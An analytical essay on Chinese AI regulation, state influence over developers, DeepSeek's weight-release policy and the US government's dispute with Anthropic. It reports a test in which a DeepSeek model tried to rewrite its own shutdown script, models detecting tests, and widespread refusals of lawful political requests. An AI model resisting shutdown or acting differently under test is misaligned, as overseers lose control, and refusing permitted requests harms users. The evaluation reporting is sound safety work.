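A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets requirements for AI models. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks. The first eight concern socialist core values and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harm to the national image. The rest range from discrimination to breaches of copyright and privacy. The list does not name biological weapons or loss of human control over a model, which Western developers' safety frameworks often address.

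The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all the risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the listed risks. The company also writes 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not. Assessors draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first set and at most 5% of those drawn from the second.

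The model must answer the questions in the second set, so a developer cannot pass simply by blocking politics. These questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The answers must not harm the national image, so the developer has to teach the model acceptable answers as well as when to refuse.

Developers can do this at several stages. Before training, they sample each source of data and reject any with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. They filter what remains with keywords, automatic classifiers and manual checks. They can then fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples that human annotators have labeled for safety. Once the service is running, the company screens what users type and suspends those who keep entering forbidden material. The standard's reference method calls for a library of at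 least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly.

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is formally a recommendation, as the T in its number indicates. But it is meant to support registration, so a company that ignored it would presumably struggle to get its chatbot approved. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

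Officials check on companies after registration. During a campaign between April and July 2025, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content, according to a CAC account that Pan and Xu quote.

### How often do Chinese models refuse?

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four Chinese and five American, 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on Chinese social media. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

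Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

The gap in refusals shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be surprising if the Chinese models were simply less capable. Training on a censored internet could also explain the refusals, though asking in English instead of Chinese made less difference than the model's country of origin. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect, but its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

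A more recent experiment better isolates what the models are avoiding. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86.1% of the requests when they were set in China, 24.0% when set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% when set in the invented place. For example, Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

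The Chinese models also often refused requests to mobilize people, even in support of the government. Across all three settings, they refused 54% of these requests, compared with 42% of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors targeted collective action more than criticism. Chatbots seem to be stricter about criticism than those censors were. The models often refused such criticism even though most of them could identify it as non-mobilizing. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four labeled it correctly 95% of the time.

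One likely reason is that a developer risks punishment for a forbidden answer but loses little by refusing a harmless request, so R is small in the inequality R > q(1 − j)L. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have built models that compete worldwide despite censorship. Most customers presumably want help with code or documents and seldom ask about petitions in Beijing.

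Refusal counts can be misleading, however. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about foreign countries fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because 23% of political answers in Chinese deflected the request, against 2% in English. American models also refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy. Fortune (2026) describes a test by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, in which American models sometimes applied authoritarian countries' speech restrictions to users elsewhere. A refusal to discuss Chinese politics therefore does not prove an order from Beijing, although refusals on the scale seen in Chinese models are hard to explain without one.

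These restrictions can still apply to users outside China. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots all kept to Beijing's official positions when testers questioned them in Chinese from accounts set to New York. A restriction trained into a model's weights also remains when people download the model, unlike a keyword filter on the company's website.

### Travel controls

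DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost. In March, The Information reported that its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding some employees' passports. Shortly before, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were advising AI leaders not to visit the United States. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and it was unclear whether an official had told High-Flyer to hold the passports or its managers had chosen to do so to protect trade secrets.

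By 2026 the state's role was more explicit. Also citing unnamed people, Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. China had previously applied such controls mainly to executives of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some top academics.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued new rules on leaving and entering the country on July 31, 2026, and they took effect on September 15. The published rules allow officials to stop citizens from leaving if those citizens have violated export control or technology transfer rules in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security (黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*). A 2012 law already gave the authorities a vaguer power to stop anyone whose departure might harm national security or interests, but the new rules explicitly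 mention technology.

On September 28 Bloomberg reported that the travel controls now extend to some families. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives must ask permission even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which summarizes the report. Two sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the requirement, and officials reportedly plan to add more people over time. Bloomberg added that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the rule applied to every restricted person's family.

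The published rules make these reports more plausible but don't fully explain them. The technology provision applies to people who have broken a rule, whereas under the reported system, people who haven't been accused of anything, including children, need permission to travel. Other governments restrict travel by some people who handle secrets, but usually as a condition of a security clearance that the person chose to accept.

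An executive whose family needs permission to travel will find it hard to move the company abroad, or to defy an official and then leave as Pavel Durov did. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious researchers may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China, since they may not be able to leave once they become important.

### Manus

The startup Manus tried to leave China early. It attracted attention in 2025 with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding and market research with little supervision. The agent ran on Western models, as Manus had not built its own. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the company closed its Chinese offices in July 2025, moved its operations to Singapore and re-incorporated its parent company there. This got it around both American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese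 limits on moving intellectual property and capital abroad.

Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus for an estimated $2 billion, and said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership". In January China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review, according to press reports.

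On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced in a single line that the law required it to block the foreign purchase of Manus, and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. The agency didn't say which laws Manus had broken, whereas the CAC had published some of its findings even in the Didi case. Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected an appropriate resolution.

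China had a real interest in the outcome because Manus's founders had developed the product there. Many governments, including the American one, review foreign purchases of sensitive technology. But it was unusual for the NDRC to claim authority over the sale of a Singapore company to an American one, apparently because the Singapore company's people and technology had come from China.

Incorporating abroad therefore protected Manus less than its founders might have hoped. A Singapore court might well have upheld the sale contract, but it could not lift a Chinese exit ban. In terms of the inequality, the company had moved to a country with a higher j, but the founders were still exposed to a legal system where j was low. An exit ban works only on people inside the country, so the founders would have been safer if they had stayed out of China, though their relatives and former colleagues there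 might still have been at risk. Meta also had business at risk, because it sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters.

This is only one prominent case. A small startup that moves to Singapore and never sells to a large American company may attract no attention. But after April 2026, a foreign buyer has to consider whether Beijing will try to undo the purchase, which makes leaving China less valuable even for founders whom no official contacts.

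### Dependence on American technology

Chinese officials also want AI developers to rely less on the United States. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek after R1's release to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of chips from the American company Nvidia. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips but ran into persistent technical problems, and could not complete a successful training run even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips for inference, the less demanding work of running a finished model. The difficulties reportedly delayed the new model's release.

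If this account is right, DeepSeek accepted a burdensome request and then departed from it when complying didn't work, with no known punishment. Officials may have been more patient because an unsuccessful DeepSeek would have been little use to them. The word "encouraged" is hard to interpret, since a company that depends on officials' goodwill may treat encouragement as an order.

The CAC was less patient about data. In September 2026 the American developer Anthropic published a report accusing DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, of passing users' questions to Anthropic's model, Claude, without telling them. The CAC then began investigating both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cites people with knowledge of the matter. Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary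 of Western reports, adds that the regulator sent staff to the companies' offices and questioned executives and employees. Officials reportedly feared that the companies had exposed sensitive data from the Chinese military, police and businesses to an American firm.

Anthropic had also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. On September 8, US law enforcement and intelligence agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and suggested that the Chinese government may have known about it. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as smears the next day. Stan (2026) points out in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Alibaba's larger campaign is not the focus of the CAC's inquiry, so the inquiry seems to concern only the users' data. Chinese regulators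 apparently considered it more harmful for Claude to receive Chinese data than for Chinese companies to train models on Claude's answers.

The inquiry could strengthen a privacy promise. If DeepSeek stops sending users' questions abroad because it fears the CAC, those users will be better protected from a foreign company but not from the Chinese state.

News organizations have also reported that Beijing considered limiting foreign access to Chinese models. Such limits would threaten DeepSeek and Alibaba's policy of releasing models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. That policy has served both companies well. The state could stop future releases but could not recall the copies people already have.

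### Allegations of military support

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said this support went beyond making its models freely available. The official alleged that DeepSeek had shared user information with the state's surveillance apparatus and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and related organizations. Reuters could not independently verify the procurement figures.

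Procurement records are better evidence than an anonymous official's word, but a tender that mentions DeepSeek shows only that the military wanted the company's model. DeepSeek released R1 under a license that lets anyone use it for nearly any purpose, so an army unit or a contractor could have installed the model without asking the company. Showing that the company helped would require a contract, a payment or evidence that its engineers did the work, and the official made none of these public.

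The CAC's reported worry about leaked military data offers some indirect support, because it implies that officials thought military users might be sending questions to DeepSeek or Moonshot. But those users could have been ordinary customers. The American government also had a motive to make the accusation, since it was trying to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. DeepSeek would probably have found it hard to refuse a request for help under the National Intelligence Law, which makes cooperation plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

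### What do companies still decide for themselves?

A Chinese AI company is far from being a government department. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025), a working paper of the European Corporate Governance Institute, examines the state as an investor, regulator and buyer. It draws on company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, and includes case studies of companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the speech recognition company iFlytek.

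As an investor, the state typically holds a minority stake. It can influence strategy through board seats or special share rights, as it can at ByteDance, but private managers, often the founders, handle day-to-day operations. As a regulator, the state sets national goals and leaves much of the implementation to provinces and cities, which tend to use subsidies, tax breaks and grants to attract companies. Companies also help shape the rules, as DeepSeek did with the standard for chatbots. When the state buys AI systems, it restricts what the supplier may do with government data. Many companies therefore train their products on public, synthetic or privately owned data, which is evidence against the common assumption that Chinese developers have unlimited access to state records.

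Cheng and Lim conclude that the relationship is collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic". That seems a fair description of much of the ordinary business of building and selling AI, but it fits the reported travel controls and the Manus order much less well. Both came to light mostly after they published their paper in September 2025. They acknowledge that public documents cannot reveal every channel of state influence. For example, a company's constitution might give its founder full control of the board without mentioning that the founder needs permission to leave China.

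Companies seem to have the most freedom where officials have no strong preference or lack the expertise to insist. They choose their models' design, their prices and most of their products, and so far they have generally decided whether to publish their weights. They have much less freedom over how their models answer political questions, the movement of important staff and sales to American buyers. Their freedom to choose chips falls in between, because officials want Huawei to succeed but also want good models. The registration tests largely ignore dangerous capabilities, so a developer that wants to test for them has to set most of its own standards.

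## Do Chinese AI firms' safety commitments hold, and against whom?

Chinese developers have promised to look for some of the dangers that the registration tests leave out, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Most were slow to explain how they would do it. DeepSeek did so on December 3, 2026, in a policy that says it may withhold the weights of its most capable models. The policy could stop DeepSeek from rushing out a dangerous model to beat a competitor, although DeepSeek's own staff will decide when to apply it. It would do little to stop a Chinese official who wanted the model, because it covers only public releases.

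### The Seoul signatories

Zhipu (now Z.AI) was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the May 2024 summit. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organizers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count three Chinese signatories because they use a later list, which had grown from sixteen companies to twenty and added MiniMax and 01.AI.

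By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, none of the three Chinese companies had published the safety framework they had promised. Five of the other seventeen companies had not published theirs either. The Chinese companies did worse, but three are too few to show that their nationality was the reason.

Zhipu moved closer to keeping its Seoul promise in August 2026, when it released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners examine the model, then gave other users access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that Zhipu's staff wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The delay may also have helped Zhipu commercially, since anyone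 who wanted the model early had to go through the company. Still, Zhipu temporarily held back a finished model, which is stronger evidence of commitment than most signatures. The guide doesn't fulfill the Seoul promise, because it is advice for any developer and doesn't commit Zhipu to anything.

### The AI Industry Alliance commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, organized the commitments. The companies promised to assess the safety of their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). They also promised to fix security vulnerabilities promptly.

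Some of the wording in the AIIA commitments is identical to the Seoul text, but Singer found differences in emphasis. They go further on protecting data and infrastructure, and include a line on safety measures for open-source projects. The Seoul commitments concentrate on red lines, the thresholds above which a risk is intolerable. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show it welcomed AI, after its crackdown on technology companies had frightened investors.

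The AIIA updated the commitments in July 2025, and five more companies signed. The new text asks signatories to strengthen how they assess the ways people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the signatories have kept these promises, because companies may test their models without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek had reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but hadn't released the results.

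Chinese officials have little reason to punish a company for keeping these promises, since registration already requires a security assessment and the industry ministry backs the AIIA. The value of q is therefore close to zero in the inequality R > q(1 − j)L.

The state may also turn the commitments into law. According to Singer, AIIA working groups drew up recommendations and a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020, and these became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require every frontier developer to maintain a safety framework.

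### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory (a nonprofit research institute) and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they hoped developers would adopt. It has the red lines that the AIIA commitments lack. For example, a model crosses a red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and its developer may then have to restrict the model's release or further development. Yellow lines are early warnings, and a developer whose model approaches one should add safeguards and oversight before continuing. The framework also recommends particular tests, including WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology.

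A second edition followed in July 2026. Many of its safeguards, such as checking customers' identities or filtering their prompts, work only if the developer controls access to the model. Publishing the weights removes that control, so Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They also want developers to consider who might misuse a model, where people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The last factor is hard to apply because people anywhere can download the weights, including in countries with weak defenses.

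Safety training does not solve the problem, because someone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have undone advanced methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, using as few as ten unrelated training examples. Removing dangerous material from the original training data works better, though a user can still supply the missing information later.

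### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but its policy contains much of what they required. In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 程 (2026) describes a 12-page summary that covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, DeepSeek will test what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) explains that DeepSeek regards a model that can deceive people as a different problem from one that also tends to do so.

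DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model through its website and programming interface and whether to publish the weights. Its servers can screen what users type and what the model answers, but these filters don't come with a downloaded copy. DeepSeek will therefore test every model without these filters before deciding whether to publish its weights.

The conditions for publishing weights depend on how the model compares with existing ones.

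| Level | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a safety margin that DeepSeek has documented internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

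DeepSeek assigns a model a level in each risk area instead of using an overall benchmark ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that is mediocre at most things could still reach L3 for cyberattacks.

Comparing models with one another is practical because nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be to cause a disaster, but it means a model's level can fall when a competitor releases a stronger one. Suppose DeepSeek classifies a model as L2 in one area in March and holds it back, and a competitor publishes a stronger model in June. DeepSeek's model, though unchanged, is now L1 in that area and no longer needs a red-line analysis. This is somewhat reasonable, since a second dangerous model adds less risk when people can already download the first. But if several developers reason this way, each release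 makes the next one easier to justify. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even when each looks acceptable by itself. DeepSeek's risk estimates are supposed to include a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, which might reveal this buildup.

The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts when it sees a need. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate a model to be independent of the teams that release it. The separation is useful, but both groups still work for a company that benefits from releasing models.

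### How DeepSeek would decide on an L3 model

L3 is probably not a remote possibility. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, FriendliAI, which hosts AI models for customers, describes an existing DeepSeek model as "broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models available". FriendliAI has a reason to praise the models it sells access to, and general benchmarks don't measure the four risks. Suppose, though, that DeepSeek's next model matches the best closed models at finding and exploiting software flaws but is below the best open models in the other three risk areas.

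DeepSeek's evaluators would switch off the service filters and test the model. The results would put it at L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else, and the L3 rating alone would trigger the strictest conditions. The evaluators would then estimate how likely and how severe the harm was, how uncertain they were, and how much the model would add to existing dangers. They would compare the remaining risk with a red line. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek takes its red-line categories from the second edition of the Shanghai framework.

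Much of the decision would depend on judgment, because DeepSeek has set no numerical limits. An engineer who wanted to publish the weights could argue that attackers already get similar help from closed models, and that defenders would benefit from a model they could run on their own computers. A cautious colleague could reply that the provider of a closed model can cut off an attacker, while DeepSeek could never withdraw published weights. Both arguments are reasonable, and the levels don't specify how large a margin is enough.

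Testing a model without its service filters does not by itself show what it could do after an attacker retrains it. Removing the filters leaves the model's own safety training in place, but an attacker would probably remove that too. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary, before any open release, to measure what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm. A model might pass DeepSeek's test without filters because it refuses to write an attack, then write one after a few hours of retraining. The policy favors safeguards that still work after release, and the evaluators could include retraining in their analysis.

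If the evaluators found a sufficient margin and the committee agreed, DeepSeek could publish the weights. Otherwise, it could postpone the release, choose a different version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It might still offer the model on its own servers, where the filters would apply.

### Who could check the decision?

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. The card will name the risks DeepSeek assessed, summarize the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain why the company released the model. Critics could then examine this information. But the case for releasing an L3 model depends on the safety margin, which DeepSeek only has to document internally, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* notes. According to ChinaTechNews,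 the company has not committed to publishing the full analysis.

If DeepSeek released the weights, outside researchers could download them and repeat the tests, which they can't do with a closed model. They might find a mistake and warn people, but too late to prevent the release, because others would already have copies. If DeepSeek withheld the weights, outsiders could not easily tell whether it did so for safety or to make customers pay for the service.

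State bodies are better placed to check whether companies keep their safety commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, reported in November 2025 that it had evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team and considered two high risk. One concern was how often the models helped people without expertise produce complete attack code, Zhang and colleagues report. Chinese officials could presumably also demand DeepSeek's internal records. They are therefore the outsiders most able to hold the company to its policy, but also the hardest for it to refuse if they wanted an exception.

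### Concordia AI's shutdown test

DeepSeek had already commissioned an outside organization, Concordia AI, to evaluate DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on November 25, 2026. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

The filters helped a good deal, but people who run a downloaded copy don't have them, so the 40% figure applies to open weights. Even 12% is high for a system that someone leaves running. Across ten such situations, if each attempt were independent, the model would try at least once about 72% of the time with filters and over 99% without them.

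These figures do not show that the model could escape human control. Changing a script in a test environment is much easier than defeating a company's security staff, and the model's behavior may have depended heavily on how Concordia described its task. Models also increasingly detect tests, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower or higher. The test is better evidence of the model's tendencies than of its capabilities, and DeepSeek's levels are based mainly on capabilities. A model could be well below the frontier in its ability to copy itself, and so count as L1 for loss of control, while resisting shutdown fairly often. DeepSeek would have to catch that resistance in its ordinary safety assessment.

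Concordia isn't fully independent of DeepSeek. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, and Concordia helped write the red lines that DeepSeek's policy refers to. DeepSeek's case for open weights also follows the guide that Concordia wrote with Zhipu almost phrase by phrase, including the claim that open models reduce "dependence on any single point of failure". Still, Concordia published a result that made DeepSeek look bad, which is some reason to trust it.

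### Is DeepSeek managing risk or pleasing Beijing?

A Chinese developer might adopt a safety policy because its managers worry about dangerous models, or because the government already wants companies to take these risks seriously. Either motive would often lead to the same document.

The Chinese state had been moving in this direction for over two years. In September 2024, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published a draft AI Safety Governance Framework. It warned that AI could spread knowledge of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and that humans could lose control of it. The government's emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and that April Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The framework's 2025 edition made preventing loss of control one of its principles. A third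 edition appeared on September 14, 2026, less than three months before DeepSeek's policy. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 also wants open-source developers to tell users about risks and specify which uses they forbid.

But the TC260 framework is not binding, and none of this forced DeepSeek to write 12 pages about when it would withhold its weights. Most other Chinese developers faced the same official guidance but had published no comparable policy by the end of 2025. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than forty American and Chinese policy documents, which found that Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice of defining and testing for dangerous capabilities but hadn't adopted it systematically. Official concern about AI risks therefore can't fully explain what DeepSeek did, though it may have made the decision safer.

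European law may also have influenced DeepSeek. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four "systemic risks" for developers to manage. DeepSeek uses the same term and nearly the same four categories, except that the European list also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek may want European companies to be able to use its models without legal worries. But its categories match the second edition of the Shanghai framework even more closely, so it may have borrowed them from there.

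DeepSeek's safety motives would be easier to separate from political ones if the company and the government wanted different things. If Beijing limits foreign access to Chinese models, as it has reportedly considered doing, and DeepSeek then withholds an L3 model, its safety policy will give it a respectable reason to do what officials already wanted. It would be more revealing if DeepSeek withheld a powerful open model that officials were eager to show off, or published an analysis that embarrassed a government agency. The policy was only days old in early December 2026, so neither had happened.

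Officials respond quickly when AI threatens the state's own operations. In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw became popular in Chinese companies and local governments. Regulators soon restricted it in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails and data. The AIIA then told organizations to monitor such agents and shut them down when they behaved abnormally. Beijing and a cautious developer may therefore agree about many risks. A promise that both support can last, but outsiders can infer little from its survival about how the developer would behave if Beijing changed its mind.

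### Restrictions on the Chinese government

None of the promises described above specifically restricts the Chinese government's use of AI models. DeepSeek's policy covers publishing a model's weights and offering the model through a website or programming interface, so it would not cover a private copy for a ministry. If DeepSeek decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, the company would still hold the weights, and the security services could ask for them. DeepSeek promises to protect its weights against theft and unauthorized access, but access by an official with a legal order would be neither.

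One of DeepSeek's licenses forbids users to automate decisions that affect people's legal rights, discriminate against people based on personal characteristics, or harm minors, according to a machine-generated summary in ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Open Source License*. Taken literally, these terms would bind police departments as well as businesses. But DeepSeek now releases most of its weights under the MIT license, which has no such terms. That is hard to reconcile with the policy, where DeepSeek lists license terms covering the four risks among its safeguards. Even with a stricter license, DeepSeek would need a Chinese court willing to enforce it against the police.

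Some other Chinese developer may have published a restriction on its own government, or agreed to one in a confidential contract. If none has, that would not prove that Chinese companies willingly help with surveillance or military work. In the inequality, a company that published such a restriction would face a high q and a low j, while R would be small because few of its customers would leave if it later gave in. Managers who dislike military work and managers who welcome it would therefore both have good reason to publish nothing. Companies can also refuse government demands without first promising to, as Alibaba and Tencent did when they withheld their customers' loan data from the central bank.

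The absence of a published promise would still matter, because it would make it easier for a company to agree to government requests. Employees who object to a government contract would have no promise to hold their managers to, as Google's staff had when they protested against a censored search engine for China. Customers would not know which uses the company would refuse, and journalists would find it harder to show that it had changed its position.

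## What happened when the US government told Anthropic to drop two restrictions?

Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. No Chinese developer is known to have published this kind of restriction on its own government. In February 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic three days to drop both restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop dealing with the company. One federal court struck down most of these orders in August, and another upheld a narrower exclusion in September.

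### The two restrictions

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California described their dealings with Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts. The military vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National security agencies had their own version of the model, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use it to analyze foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations, but the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance applied throughout.

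Both restrictions were purely contractual. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what military users typed. If an agency had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak, and could then have sued or declined to supply the next version.

Claude can also refuse a request because of how Anthropic trained it, even if the contract allows the request. In 2025 it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The difference between a contract term and a trained refusal became important in court.

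### "All lawful uses"

In fall 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. This objection might no longer apply as models improve. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". If he was right, a promise to stay within the law offered little protection, since some uses might be lawful only because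 Congress had never considered them.

The demand applied to other AI companies too. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. By then both sides were making their case in public. Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI surveillance and weapons, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

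Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security systems, and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

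These two threats seem contradictory, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to give up. Lin later cited them as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. She seems right, because forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military would make little sense. But the department could have meant both threats if it objected only to the restrictions, since getting rid of either the restrictions or Anthropic would have solved its problem.

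Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

### The orders of February 27

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media. He told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period.

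Hegseth posted a little over an hour later, ordering his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from buying Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

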